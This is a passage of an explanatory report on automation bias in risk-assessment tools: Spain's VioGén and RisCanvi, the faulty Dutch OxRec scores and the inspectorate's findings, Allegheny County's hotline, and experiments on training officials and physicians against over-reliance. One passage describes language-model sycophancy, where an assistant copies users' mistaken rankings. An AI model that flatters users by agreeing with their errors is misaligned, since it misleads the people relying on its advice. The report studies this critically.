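In the ministry's book, González Álvarez and colleagues write that officers' agreement with the automatic result is usually very high, around 95%. They give the figure in parentheses and credit it to a 2014 study by Jorge Zurita, who is also listed among the book's collaborators. They include no sample size, period or breakdown by risk level with it.

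Others have repeated the 95% figure with growing confidence. Eticas presents it as a finding from its own data, although it cites the same 2014 study, and at one point changes 95% of ratings to 95% of officers. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026), a legal critique of VioGén, credits the figure to Eticas. The figure comes from a single study that predates the forms police have used since 2016, but a reader who saw it in all these places might think several studies had found it.

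The agreement rate also doesn't measure how much officers rely on the software, partly because they supply the answers it scores. An officer who thinks a woman is in serious danger may answer "yes" to every doubtful item, get a high rating and have no reason to override it. Agreement would then be high because the officer's own judgment had shaped the rating.

Which 5% of ratings officers changed also matters. In 2015, only about 6% of active cases were rated "medium" or above. Officers could have set a large share of these serious ratings if they used their overrides mainly to move women into those levels, but if they used them on trivial cases, the software decided nearly all the ratings that mattered.

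The rules on overrides may have changed as well. The 2018 book says that officers who disagree with a rating can assign the level they think more appropriate and give their reasons. AlgorithmWatch and Eticas, writing after the 2019 reform, say officers can only raise the level. Under that rule, an officer who thinks a rating is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the case appears in the statistics as agreement.

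Eticas concludes that officers are letting the system decide for them. That is plausible, because a higher rating commits the police to more patrols and earlier reassessments, which gives a tired officer a reason to accept a low one. Eticas also mentions a suggestion that officers deferred more when the pandemic increased their workload, but has no data on this. The Dane County trial, which hid the score in half of cases, is much better evidence about reliance than anything available on VioGén.

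### Itziar P.

On 24 February 2018, Itziar P., a psychologist in the city of Castellón, reported her husband to the police. She had recorded him saying, "We will all end up dead and me in jail". She also said he had slapped their six-year-old daughter and smashed their younger daughter's buggy. The officer completed the form, which produced a risk rating of "low".

She asked a judge to bar him from seeing the children. According to AlgorithmWatch, the judge refused, partly because of the low rating. On 25 September, while the two girls were staying with him, he killed them and then himself.

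This is the clearer of the two Spanish cases, because the rating was among the judge's reasons, though the judge had others and might have refused anyway. But the rating was poorly suited to the court's question. The developers had built the formula to predict new violence against the woman, and the judge had to decide whether the children would be safe with their father. A low rating could have been a fair estimate of the danger to Itziar P. but almost no evidence that her daughters would be safe.

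The officer did not have to accept the rating either. If the officer heard the recordings and left the rating unchanged, that looks like a commission error. The 2019 reform added a warning for cases with children at risk. The warning makes this particular mistake less likely, but a judge can still use a rating to answer a question it was not designed for.

### Lina

In January 2025, a woman named Lina went to the police in Benalmádena. Her ex-partner had been threatening her and, she said, had raised his hand as if to hit her. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that she then asked a specialist court in Málaga for a restraining order, which the judge refused. She died in a fire at her home on 9 February. The police arrested her ex-partner, who had allegedly let himself in with his key.

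Nobody has shown that the rating influenced the refusal. The court authorities did not allow the BBC to interview the judge. María del Carmen Gutiérrez, another judge who handles such cases in Málaga, explained that an order requires both evidence of a crime and a serious danger to the woman. The judge in Lina's case could have accepted that she was in danger but found the evidence too weak. If so, a rating of "extreme" might not have helped. Gutiérrez also said that she sometimes grants orders to women with the lowest ratings and sometimes finds no danger where the rating is "medium" or "high".

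Deferring to the score would not clearly have led to a refusal either. In 2021 about 87% of active cases were rated below "medium", although the word suggests the middle of the scale. A judge who knew this would have read Lina's "medium" rating as a warning, but one who didn't might have thought her case was ordinary. The label "high" on Static-99R can also mislead, by suggesting a greater danger than the underlying numbers justify.

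The rating had a more direct effect on the police. Because Lina was rated "medium", they had 30 days to reassess her instead of the week they would have had at "high", and she died before the deadline. Under the measures in the ministry's 2018 book, officers are also supposed to press a woman rated "high" to move to a shelter or a relative's home for the first few days. That could have saved Lina, who died in her own home, but she might have declined, or he might have found her.

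Both cases became known because someone died. A fair assessment would also count the women whom a rating saved, who are harder to identify. Ángeles Carmona, who headed the judicial council's observatory on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a man in Seville who had to wear a tracking wristband after VioGén rated the risk as high. Police saw its signal moving quickly towards the woman's home and arrived as he was trying to suffocate her.

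Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has studied how VioGén influences police and courts. The ministry has the records to begin such a study. It could compare how often judges grant restraining orders to women who score just below and just above the cut-off for "medium", as Albright did with bail decisions in Kentucky. An unusually high number of women just above the cut-off would suggest that officers adjust their answers to get the rating they want.

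### VioGén 2

Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) set new rules, effective 30 June 2025, for a rebuilt system called VioGén 2. The rules abolish the level "no risk detected". The ministry says the label was inaccurate because some women who had it later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low", and police must reassess women at that level within 60 days if a court order is in force and within 90 days if not.

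The change removes a misleading label, but it doesn't improve the prediction, and it leaves the judge with less information. If the ministry kept the other cut-offs and the mix of cases resembled that of 2021, about 87% of women would now be rated "low". Nearly half of them would previously have been rated one level higher than the rest.

Officers may raise the automatic level when they have evidence that the form doesn't cover, but they may not lower it. This is a reasonable precaution because a missed attack can be fatal, but it prevents officers from correcting levels that are too high, and false alarms use up patrols that other women need. Officers also see the automatic level before they decide whether to raise it, so it may still anchor their judgment.

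The new rules partly address the quality of the answers. Officers should check the woman's account against other sources and mark as few items as possible "not known". They can redo the form until the file goes to the judge, for up to 72 hours. An override rate would not reveal poor answers. Carmona recalled a woman so frightened that she reported her husband only for taking her car keys, and he killed her the next day. An officer who accepts a low rating in such a case may be relying more on an incomplete interview than on the formula.

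The judge now receives a report that lists every item with its answer, along with automatic notices if the software classifies the case as potentially lethal, detects a possible risk to children or finds that the man has a record of violence against other women. The first two notices recommend a further expert assessment. They should make the worst cases harder to overlook, but they could also encourage omission errors if judges come to expect a notice and look less carefully at files without one. After later assessments, the police have to inform the judge only if the risk level has gone up.

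The instruction also requires everyone with access to the system to pass a course on data protection and renew it periodically. For risk assessment, police forces must include the new rules in their training programs.

Sanz Gallardo sees the reform as an attempt to restore human judgment, but argues that a judge cannot decide independently based on a category without seeing how it was reached. The report's list of answers partly addresses this objection, since a judge can check whether the man really has a weapon. But the judge still can't tell how much the weapon counted, which is the same kind of problem Eric Loomis had in Wisconsin. Sanz Gallardo's evidence that people follow the rating is the 95% figure, which predates VioGén 2 and so can't show whether the new system has changed anything.

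### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia has its own police system for domestic violence, and its prisons use an instrument called RisCanvi. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, explains that RisCanvi estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending and of other dangerous conduct. It has a short screening version and a full one. Its results reach the courts, as VioGén's ratings do, and researchers have analysed provincial court judgments that deal with it.

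The 95% figure doesn't show how often Catalan prison staff depart from RisCanvi, and the two systems would need different rules on overrides. Raising a VioGén rating gives the woman more protection and puts most of the extra burden on the police, whereas raising a prisoner's RisCanvi rating may keep the prisoner locked up for longer. A rule that let staff raise ratings but not lower them would be cautious for VioGén but harsh for RisCanvi, because a prisoner with a mistakenly high score would depend on a judge to notice the error.

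Lawyers also disagree about which safeguards apply. Sanz Gallardo treats VioGén as a high-risk system under the European Union's AI Act. Martínez Garay reads the act's definition of artificial intelligence as excluding VioGén and RisCanvi, because neither adapts after officials start using it. RisCanvi's exclusion could change, since an audit the Catalan government commissioned led to proposals to add artificial intelligence to it.

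## The Netherlands: reoffending scores that were wrong from 2018

Dutch probation officers agree with their main risk score in 78% of cases, less often than Spanish police reportedly agree with VioGén. But from 2018 the Dutch software calculated that score with the wrong formulas, and nobody noticed for about seven years.

Officers at the three Dutch probation services must complete the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) whenever they advise a prosecutor or judge about a suspect or offender. On 12 February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which concluded that the services were not using OxRec responsibly. The services suspended it the same day.

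### Thirteen answers and a percentage

An officer first reads the client's record, talks to him and people around him, and works through a questionnaire on nine areas of life, such as housing, debts and addiction. The officer then answers OxRec's 13 multiple-choice questions, which cover sex, age, time in detention, violent convictions, marriage, schooling, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol, drugs and mental health. The software estimates the chance of any new offence and of a new violent offence, within one year and within two. It might give a man a 36% chance of any offence within two years, labelled "medium", and a 7% chance of a violent one, labelled "low".

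Researchers at Oxford University built the tool in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic changes the rate at which people reoffend. Each answer adds a number *b* to a total, multiplying the predicted rate by *e* to the power *b*. In the formula for violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364, which cuts the rate to about a quarter. Drug misuse adds 0.4117, which raises it by about half.

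The developers then tested OxRec on Dutch data at the probation services' request. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues followed 9,072 released prisoners and 6,329 people on probation for two years (*Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, 2019). OxRec considerably overestimated their risk, so the developers lowered every prediction by the same factor. This brought the average prediction into line with the Dutch reoffending rate but could not improve how OxRec ranked people against each other. The AUC, which measures that ranking, was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden.

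### What was wrong

The inspectors read the source code and found three programming faults that had been there since the launch.

OxRec has separate formulas for prisoners and for people who are not in prison. In the most serious error, the software applied each formula to the wrong group, so prisoners' scores came out too low and everyone else's too high.

The software also used the wrong weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending, 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. This lowered a drug user's predicted rate of reoffending by only about 6%, so a man who should have scored 40% would have scored roughly 38%.

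The third fault did no harm because the swap happened to cancel it out. The software wrongly treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner, but because of the swap it gave them the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula.

Other problems came from how the services had adapted the tool. Its weights were still based on data about Swedish people imprisoned between 2001 and 2009, although Dutch officers also use it for suspects who have not been convicted. The Dutch and Swedish definitions differed for 11 of the 13 questions. For example, having a job in Sweden meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after one's children.

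Two of the original questions were missing. The services dropped migration background because using it would have been direct discrimination. But they kept its weight in the formula and gave every client 30.75% of it, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. The other question was about severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch validation data did not record it, so the formula scores every client as if they did not have it, and an officer who knows that a client is psychotic cannot enter this.

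Filling in an average for a missing answer is reasonable for estimating the overall rate in a large group, but it guarantees an error for an individual. A person either has a migration background or doesn't, so a value of 30.75% is wrong for everyone. The inspectors proposed estimating all the weights again without the missing questions, since each weight depends on which other questions are in the model. The services could have done this with the data they had been collecting since 2018.

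Dropping the question about migration did not end concerns about discrimination. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The services replied that OxRec contained no question about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed predictions by only 0–2% on average. The inspectorate argued that such a small effect counted against using the score, because the Dutch human rights institute accepts such a variable only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the predictions. Income raises the same concern, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

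### How far off the scores were

To measure the effect of the errors, the inspectors listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. They calculated the score for each combination twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

| | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with a score that was too low | 75% | 58% |
| Average error when too low | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
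| Average error when too high | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The category was therefore wrong for about 21% of the combinations for general reoffending and 6% for violence. The figure for violence is lower because the two swapped formulas differ less there.

These are shares of combinations, though news reports and questions in parliament treated them as shares of cases. In a list of all combinations, a rare type of client appears as often as a common one. Half of the combinations describe women, for instance, while women made up about 9% of the people in Fazel and colleagues' Dutch data. If the inspectors varied severe mental illness like any other yes-or-no answer, half of the combinations included that too.

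The direction of the errors is also less certain than the table suggests. The swap made scores too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else, so the share of real clients whose scores were too high depends on how many were in prison. Three of the four possible answers about time in detention are for six months or more, which probably made long-term prisoners a larger share of the simulation than of an officer's caseload. If so, the software exaggerated the risk of more people than the 75% figure implies.

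Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, replied to the inspectorate in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). He pointed out that the programming errors were in the local software, which the developers had no part in. He also denied that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, saying the developers had revised it for Dutch use. The revision did use Dutch data, but only to lower all the predictions together, and the relative weights still came from the Swedish data.

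Fazel mainly objected that the inspectorate had overstated the effect. His own simulation of 100,000 people found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent. Simulating people is better than counting combinations if the simulated people resemble real clients. But it is unclear whether the quoted figure refers to violence or to any offence, and whether errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the inspectors' results for general reoffending, the average error is about 5 points if every error counts in full, and about 2 points if overestimates offset underestimates. For violence it is about 1 point even without any offsetting. The results of the two simulations may therefore be closer than Fazel's objection suggests.

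Fazel argued that leaving out severe mental illness could hardly matter because no more than 3% of comparable groups have it. That is right on average, but it doesn't help a judge deciding about someone in that 3%. With about 43,500 assessments a year, 3% would be about 1,300 assessments.

### The score before the verdict

The services describe OxRec as a mirror in which officers can check their own judgment, but this works only if officers have already formed one. In the Dutch software, OxRec was the last step before the officer's final judgment, and the screen prompted officers for that judgment as soon as it had displayed the score. The inspectorate saw a risk that this order would lead officers to anchor on the score. A simple fix would have been to ask for a provisional judgment before showing the score.

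An officer could depart from OxRec but had to give reasons. The software automatically copied the percentage and the category into the advisory report, so the officer couldn't leave them out without anyone noticing.

Training also encouraged officers to rely on the scores. The official material told them that the instruments supplemented their judgment and did not replace it, but a podcast from the services' own academy urged them not to push OxRec aside, because their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. OxRec's AUC was 0.68 with the correct formulas, which is a real but modest improvement, but the officers did not have those formulas.

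The podcast also discussed what to do when OxRec rates a client "low" but the officer thinks "medium". It suggested that the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two below the cut-off, and adjust the professional judgment accordingly. The inspectorate reads this as encouragement to adopt the score. It could equally be read as sensible advice not to abandon a "medium" rating just because the score is slightly below the cut-off, at 29% for example.

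The inspectors interviewed five officers about what they did in practice. Officers said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it left them with less to think through and justify, and that it could decide doubtful cases. Some also insisted that they still had to justify their verdict in full and could depart from the score. Five interviews are too few to show which attitude is more common.

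The 78% agreement rate from 2023 and 2024 doesn't show whether officers relied on the software. If the inspectors' simulation matched the real caseload, the software gave the right category 79% of the time. An officer who ignored it and always chose the category a correct OxRec would have given would then agree with the faulty version in 79% of cases. An officer who copied the software's category four times out of five, without much thought, would have nearly the same agreement rate.

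The university study *Validatiestudie risico- en beschermende factoren van de RISC* (Van den Berg, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2021) analysed what officers' final verdicts depended on. According to the inspectorate's summary, the OxRec score and the client's criminal record had the most influence, but OxRec was not decisive. For violent reoffending, it was the single most important factor. This is evidence that the score influenced the verdicts, though the study could not show what the same officers would have concluded without it.

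Officers use Static-99R and two related scales for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. They train for about six months to assess these men, study the scales at length, and can see how many points each answer earned. They cannot see the weights in OxRec, and the inspectorate found that they learned too little about how it works to recognize the clients for whom it is less reliable. Yet officers agreed with the sexual offence scales more often than with OxRec, in 82.1% of cases. The better-trained officers may have had good reasons to agree, but knowing more about an instrument evidently does not necessarily lead officers to depart from it more often.

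### Into the courtroom

Every advisory report states that the officer used OxRec and gives the percentage and the category. According to the government's public entry on the tool, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Algorithm Register, the results are in an appendix, and the report goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge. A "high" rating on OxRec means a much greater risk than a "high" rating on Static-99R.

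The inspectors searched published Dutch judgments and found 97 that referred to an OxRec estimate. All 97 cited the prediction of general reoffending, which had the larger errors. Most gave only the category, and a few also gave the percentage. The Netherlands publishes only some of its judgments, so the real number must be higher. A judge may cite a score to support a conclusion reached on other grounds, as Judge Horne said he had done with COMPAS in the Loomis case, so a mention does not prove that the score changed the sentence.

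The score can also gain weight in court more subtly, by seeming to confirm the officer's verdict independently. The judge receives the verdict and the OxRec category side by side, and they match in 78% of cases. The officer gave the verdict just after seeing the score, so the verdict may partly reflect the score.

The inspectorate did not examine how the errors affected the officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. The internal justice ministry note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) acknowledges that the officers' advice influences whether courts hold suspects before trial and which sentences they impose. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a member of parliament asked whether the government knew of anyone whom a court had demonstrably punished too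 harshly because of an algorithm's estimate. State Secretary Claudia van Bruggen answered that it did not, but nobody had looked for such cases.

The government does not intend to investigate the effects of the wrong scores. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), its formal response, argues that these effects cannot be established afterwards because every piece of advice rested on a human judgment, and nobody can reconstruct what the officer would have concluded with a different score.

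This is true of a single case, but it's much less convincing for 43,500 cases a year. The services seem to have kept both the officers' answers and their verdicts, since the inspectorate suggested retraining OxRec on the answers and obtained agreement rates based on the verdicts. Anyone with those files could recalculate the scores with the right formulas, except for the missing question on severe mental illness, and see whether the verdicts followed the correct score or the one on the screen. The services also corrected the swap in autumn 2025. If officers relied on OxRec, their verdicts on prisoners should have become more pessimistic then, although the prisoners were much the same. These checks wouldn't identify the individuals who got the wrong sentence, but they would show whether there were likely to be many.

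### Allegheny County's better luck

De-Arteaga and colleagues have already done a study of this kind on the software fault at Allegheny County's child neglect hotline. They analysed 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced its tool in August 2016. They had the score the models should have produced for every call, and also the score the worker saw for the later calls.

The workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Among families whose correct score was high enough for the "mandatory screen-in" label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

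They also resisted many of its mistakes. Workers investigated 66% of the families when the label appeared, but only 57% of those who should not have had it. The contrast was sharper when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. Among the families they visited in that range, social workers went on to provide services to more than half of those with understated scores and about 15% of the others.

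The workers were less good at spotting overstated scores. Outside the highest range, they investigated families with overstated scores about as often as families with correct ones. An investigation rate of 57% is still high for families who should not have had the label, though some of them may have needed a visit for reasons the models did not consider.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations for the workers' success. Workers could still open the county's records, so they could see a family's true history even when the software fed zeros into the models instead. They had also made these decisions for years without a score and knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

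Dutch officers were worse placed on both counts. They could answer the 13 questions correctly and still get a wrong score, because the fault was in how the software processed the answers. An officer can find out whether a client uses drugs but can't tell from the screen whether the formula gives drug use a weight of 0.512 or 0.571. Anyone who joined after 2018 had never advised a court without OxRec. Officers often don't learn whether a client reoffended, so even consistently too-low scores for prisoners would not have looked wrong to them over time.

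The Dutch officers may still have compensated for the wrong scores. An officer who had just interviewed a psychotic client could raise the risk verdict whatever the client's OxRec score, much as the Allegheny workers relied on what they heard over the phone. Until somebody compares the verdicts with the correct scores, it is unfair to assume that the Dutch officers did worse than the Allegheny workers.

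The Allegheny workers did not need to know that the software was broken to decide well, and there is no sign that they knew. But to find a fault in a formula, somebody has to work out a few cases by hand and compare the results with the software's. OxRec's weights and formulas were public, unlike those of COMPAS, so a defence lawyer with a calculator and some statistics could in principle have caught the error at any time. The inspectorate found that the services had too few software tests to catch it themselves, and no person or body with overall responsibility for the instruments. Waarmaarraar.nl's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering* quotes the inspectorate's Arjen Schmidt, who blamed a lack of checks and expertise.

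### The pause

The inspectorate told the services' directors about its first findings in July 2025, and the ministry heard at about the same time. Officers kept using OxRec for another seven months. At the usual rate, that is about 25,000 assessments, many of them made before the services corrected the swap. Van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, explained that the services needed time to agree on new working methods and could not responsibly have stopped sooner.

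The delay suggests that the services depended on OxRec more than the word "mirror" implies. If it were only a mirror at the end of the process, officers should have been able to do without it the next day. The services had also told the inspectorate that stopping would cause serious operational problems, and the inspectorate did not formally recommend a halt. Still, a tool can become hard to remove without deciding any particular case, for instance because it saves officers time.

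Since 12 February 2026, officers have assessed the risk of reoffending without OxRec, with safeguards such as review by a second person or a discussion among colleagues. They still use Static-99R and the tools that accompany it, in which the inspectors found no programming faults. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed four days after the pause began, lists OxRec as "in development", with a new validation under way. The services have promised to check the software in full before they use it again, and to investigate whether the neighbourhood and income questions discriminate. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid reported that the services had corrected the swap, but not whether they had also corrected the fault it had masked.

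The government wants officers to resume using OxRec once the improvements are complete, because it thinks the tool improves efficiency and consistency. It expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but no update appears to have come out by early December.

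## Experiments on training against over-reliance

Dutch probation officers had training in OxRec, but the podcast from their academy encouraged them to trust the score over their own judgment. Training can mean warning people about automation bias, teaching them how a tool works, letting them use it while it fails, or giving them practice cases and revealing the right answer after each one. Researchers have tried all four, mostly on students, pilots and doctors.

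Making people defer less to a tool doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Suppose a tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 75 cases out of 100, and training makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They reject 2.5 more wrong answers but also 7.5 more right ones, so they make five more mistakes than before. If the tool is right in a share *q* of cases and people follow it less often by *k* across the board, the change in their accuracy is

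*k* × (1 − 2*q*)

If training reduces how often people follow right and wrong advice by the same amount, it leads to more mistakes overall with any tool that is right more than half of the time. With a tool that is right 75% of the time, training helps only if it reduces how often people follow wrong advice by more than three times as much as it reduces how often they follow right advice. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a court may not.

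### Warnings in the flight simulator

Skitka's report to NASA includes a second experiment with the flight simulator, in which 144 students flew alone or in pairs. The automated aid failed as often as before, and all the students got the same general warning about it. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's directions and another that they must. They told the remaining students that they must check too, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

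On average, students who could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong directions, those who had to check followed 3.31, and those who had heard about the errors followed 2.59. Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference. It cut commission errors by about a third, though these students still followed 43% of the wrong directions. The reduction was larger than the Wisconsin cautions achieved with lay people's bail decisions, perhaps because the students also learned what to do about the problem.

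Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every direction, which had no detectable effect. Adding a second crew member had no detectable effect either, although the co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the instruments. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to work through.

Nothing in the experiment changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six, so in the published version Skitka, Mosier and Burdick claim success only for commission errors. A student who gets a wrong direction can check it, but will notice a missing one only by continuing to watch the gauges. In court, an omission error might be overlooking a threat recorded in the file of a man with a low risk score. A lecture on automation bias would probably do little to help an official find it.

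Skitka does not report whether the trained students rejected more correct directions. They had little reason to, since a suspicious student could check the gauge and follow the direction if it was right. A judge who is suspicious of a risk score can't check it this way and may simply discount it.

Skitka also mentions a parallel experiment at NASA's Ames research center, which Kathleen Mosier and others published in 2001. Professional pilots flying in pairs still made both kinds of error, but the experiment included no solo pilots, so it couldn't show whether a second pilot helped.

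Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some professional pilots that they would be accountable for how they flew, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable regardless of what they were told were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with. In an experiment with students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, making participants responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias, according to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring.

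De-Arteaga and colleagues think this result matters for elected judges and other officials in the public eye, but the effect on those officials would depend on what they have to answer for. The students had to answer for accuracy, so mistakes in either direction counted against them. A judge who has to answer only for releases that go wrong has a reason to follow every recommendation to detain, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

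Reviews of the older research seem to disagree about training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. A 2012 review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which focused on health care, lists training and an emphasis on accountability among the measures that can reduce it. Both can be right, since a lesson that removes a third of commission errors reduces the bias without preventing it.

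### Letting people see the tool fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared telling people that a tool can fail with letting them see it fail. In the experiment, 24 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. They spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. In a second session, they got an automated aid that announced faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs.

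All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenters made sure they noticed. For the other half, it worked perfectly. In the test that followed, which had 14 faults, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only heard about failures overlooked it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. At the second missed fault, the figures were 22% and 18%, presumably because both groups had by then seen the aid miss something.

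The experience did not protect them from a different kind of failure. About three quarters of the students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who instead saw wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent.

Checking more also did not guarantee a better decision. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. These students either misread the evidence or gave it less weight than the aid's diagnosis.

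The groups were small, and the test contained only one wrong diagnosis. But if the pattern holds for risk scores, officials would need to see each kind of failure separately. A probation officer who has seen software score someone using another man's convictions may learn to check names and dates, but not to notice that a scale doesn't account for a man's stroke.

Some people are introduced to a tool through a run of correct suggestions, and an official who starts on easy cases gets a similar introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of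 the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. All the readers began with the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment could not measure how much that introduction contributed to the errors.

### Courses on AI

Many employers now offer AI literacy courses, which teach what AI systems can do, where they go wrong and how to question their output. Most of the recent experiments on these courses involve language models, which write text, rather than instruments that calculate a score.

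The best-known trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in it had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with their usual reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

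Physicians with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with the faulty set averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations in the faulty set were wrong, so if the physicians did equally well on the other half, they scored about 28 points lower where the recommendation was wrong. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the advice.

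A 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to over-reliance. But we can't tell from the trial whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 10 points or 30.

The same problem affects *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 185 medical students heard a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups said the AI had influenced them more than the remaining students did. They seem to have noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their answers had become more accurate.

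Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, compared people before and after training. Their 60 participants completed two rounds of ranking tasks about survival, working first alone and then with an AI assistant in each round. Between the rounds, they learned how to write better instructions for the assistant. For some, the lesson focused on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user who is wrong. Afterwards the assistant copied fewer of the participants' mistaken rankings, so its advice improved, but it still contained some errors from the conversation.

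A risk instrument can also give officers back their own opinion, as VioGén may do when an officer answers the doubtful items to match what they already think. The formula is fixed, so better instructions to the software won't help, and somebody has to check the officer's answers instead.

Teaching people how a tool works may also not help them spot its mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Facebook's News Feed in which explanations helped people understand the system but not judge whether its output was correct. Likewise, Dutch officers would not have discovered OxRec's programming faults from a lesson on how it works.

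A little knowledge may even increase deference. In an experiment published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify targets with the help of advice. Those who knew least about AI tended slightly towards algorithm aversion. Automation bias appeared among people who knew somewhat more, and leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge instead of teaching it, so other differences between these people could explain the pattern. Still, a short course might increase deference if it taught officers that formulas often predict better than people, but not how modest the advantage is or when it disappears.

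### Practice with the right answers

Practice with feedback looks more promising, at least where the right answer is immediately available. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions with a language model's advice and learned the correct answer after each round. Over a few rounds, they adjusted how much they followed the model based on its accuracy. Such practice is more useful than general scepticism because people can learn to follow an accurate tool more as well as an inaccurate one less.

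Feedback made no difference in Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment with Broward defendants, perhaps because participants could learn so little about the tool from each outcome. A tool that is right 68% of the time has almost a one-in-five chance of being right in five or fewer of ten cases. A person who sees ten outcomes could easily conclude that the tool is no better than chance, or that it is much more accurate than it is.

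Officials usually get even less feedback than this. The 2026 paper notes that feedback in real settings is often delayed or missing. An agency could make up for some of the delay by showing officials closed cases with known outcomes, preferably hundreds, so that they see how often people with each score reoffended. But these cases would include only people whom someone had chosen to release.

### Changing the procedure

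An agency can change what officials see and when they see it, instead of training them. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews several such measures, including delaying the advice, asking people to decide before they see it, and showing how certain the system is. It concludes that explaining the advice does not by itself reduce over-reliance.

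In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants used an AI system that combined several kinds of input and was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based on each kind of input, an explanation, or both. With the extra information, the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. But the extra information mainly made people follow the advice more often, and did not make them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

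Across all the displays, participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. This means they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They had some ability to spot mistakes, but someone who followed every suggestion would have done better than any of the groups.

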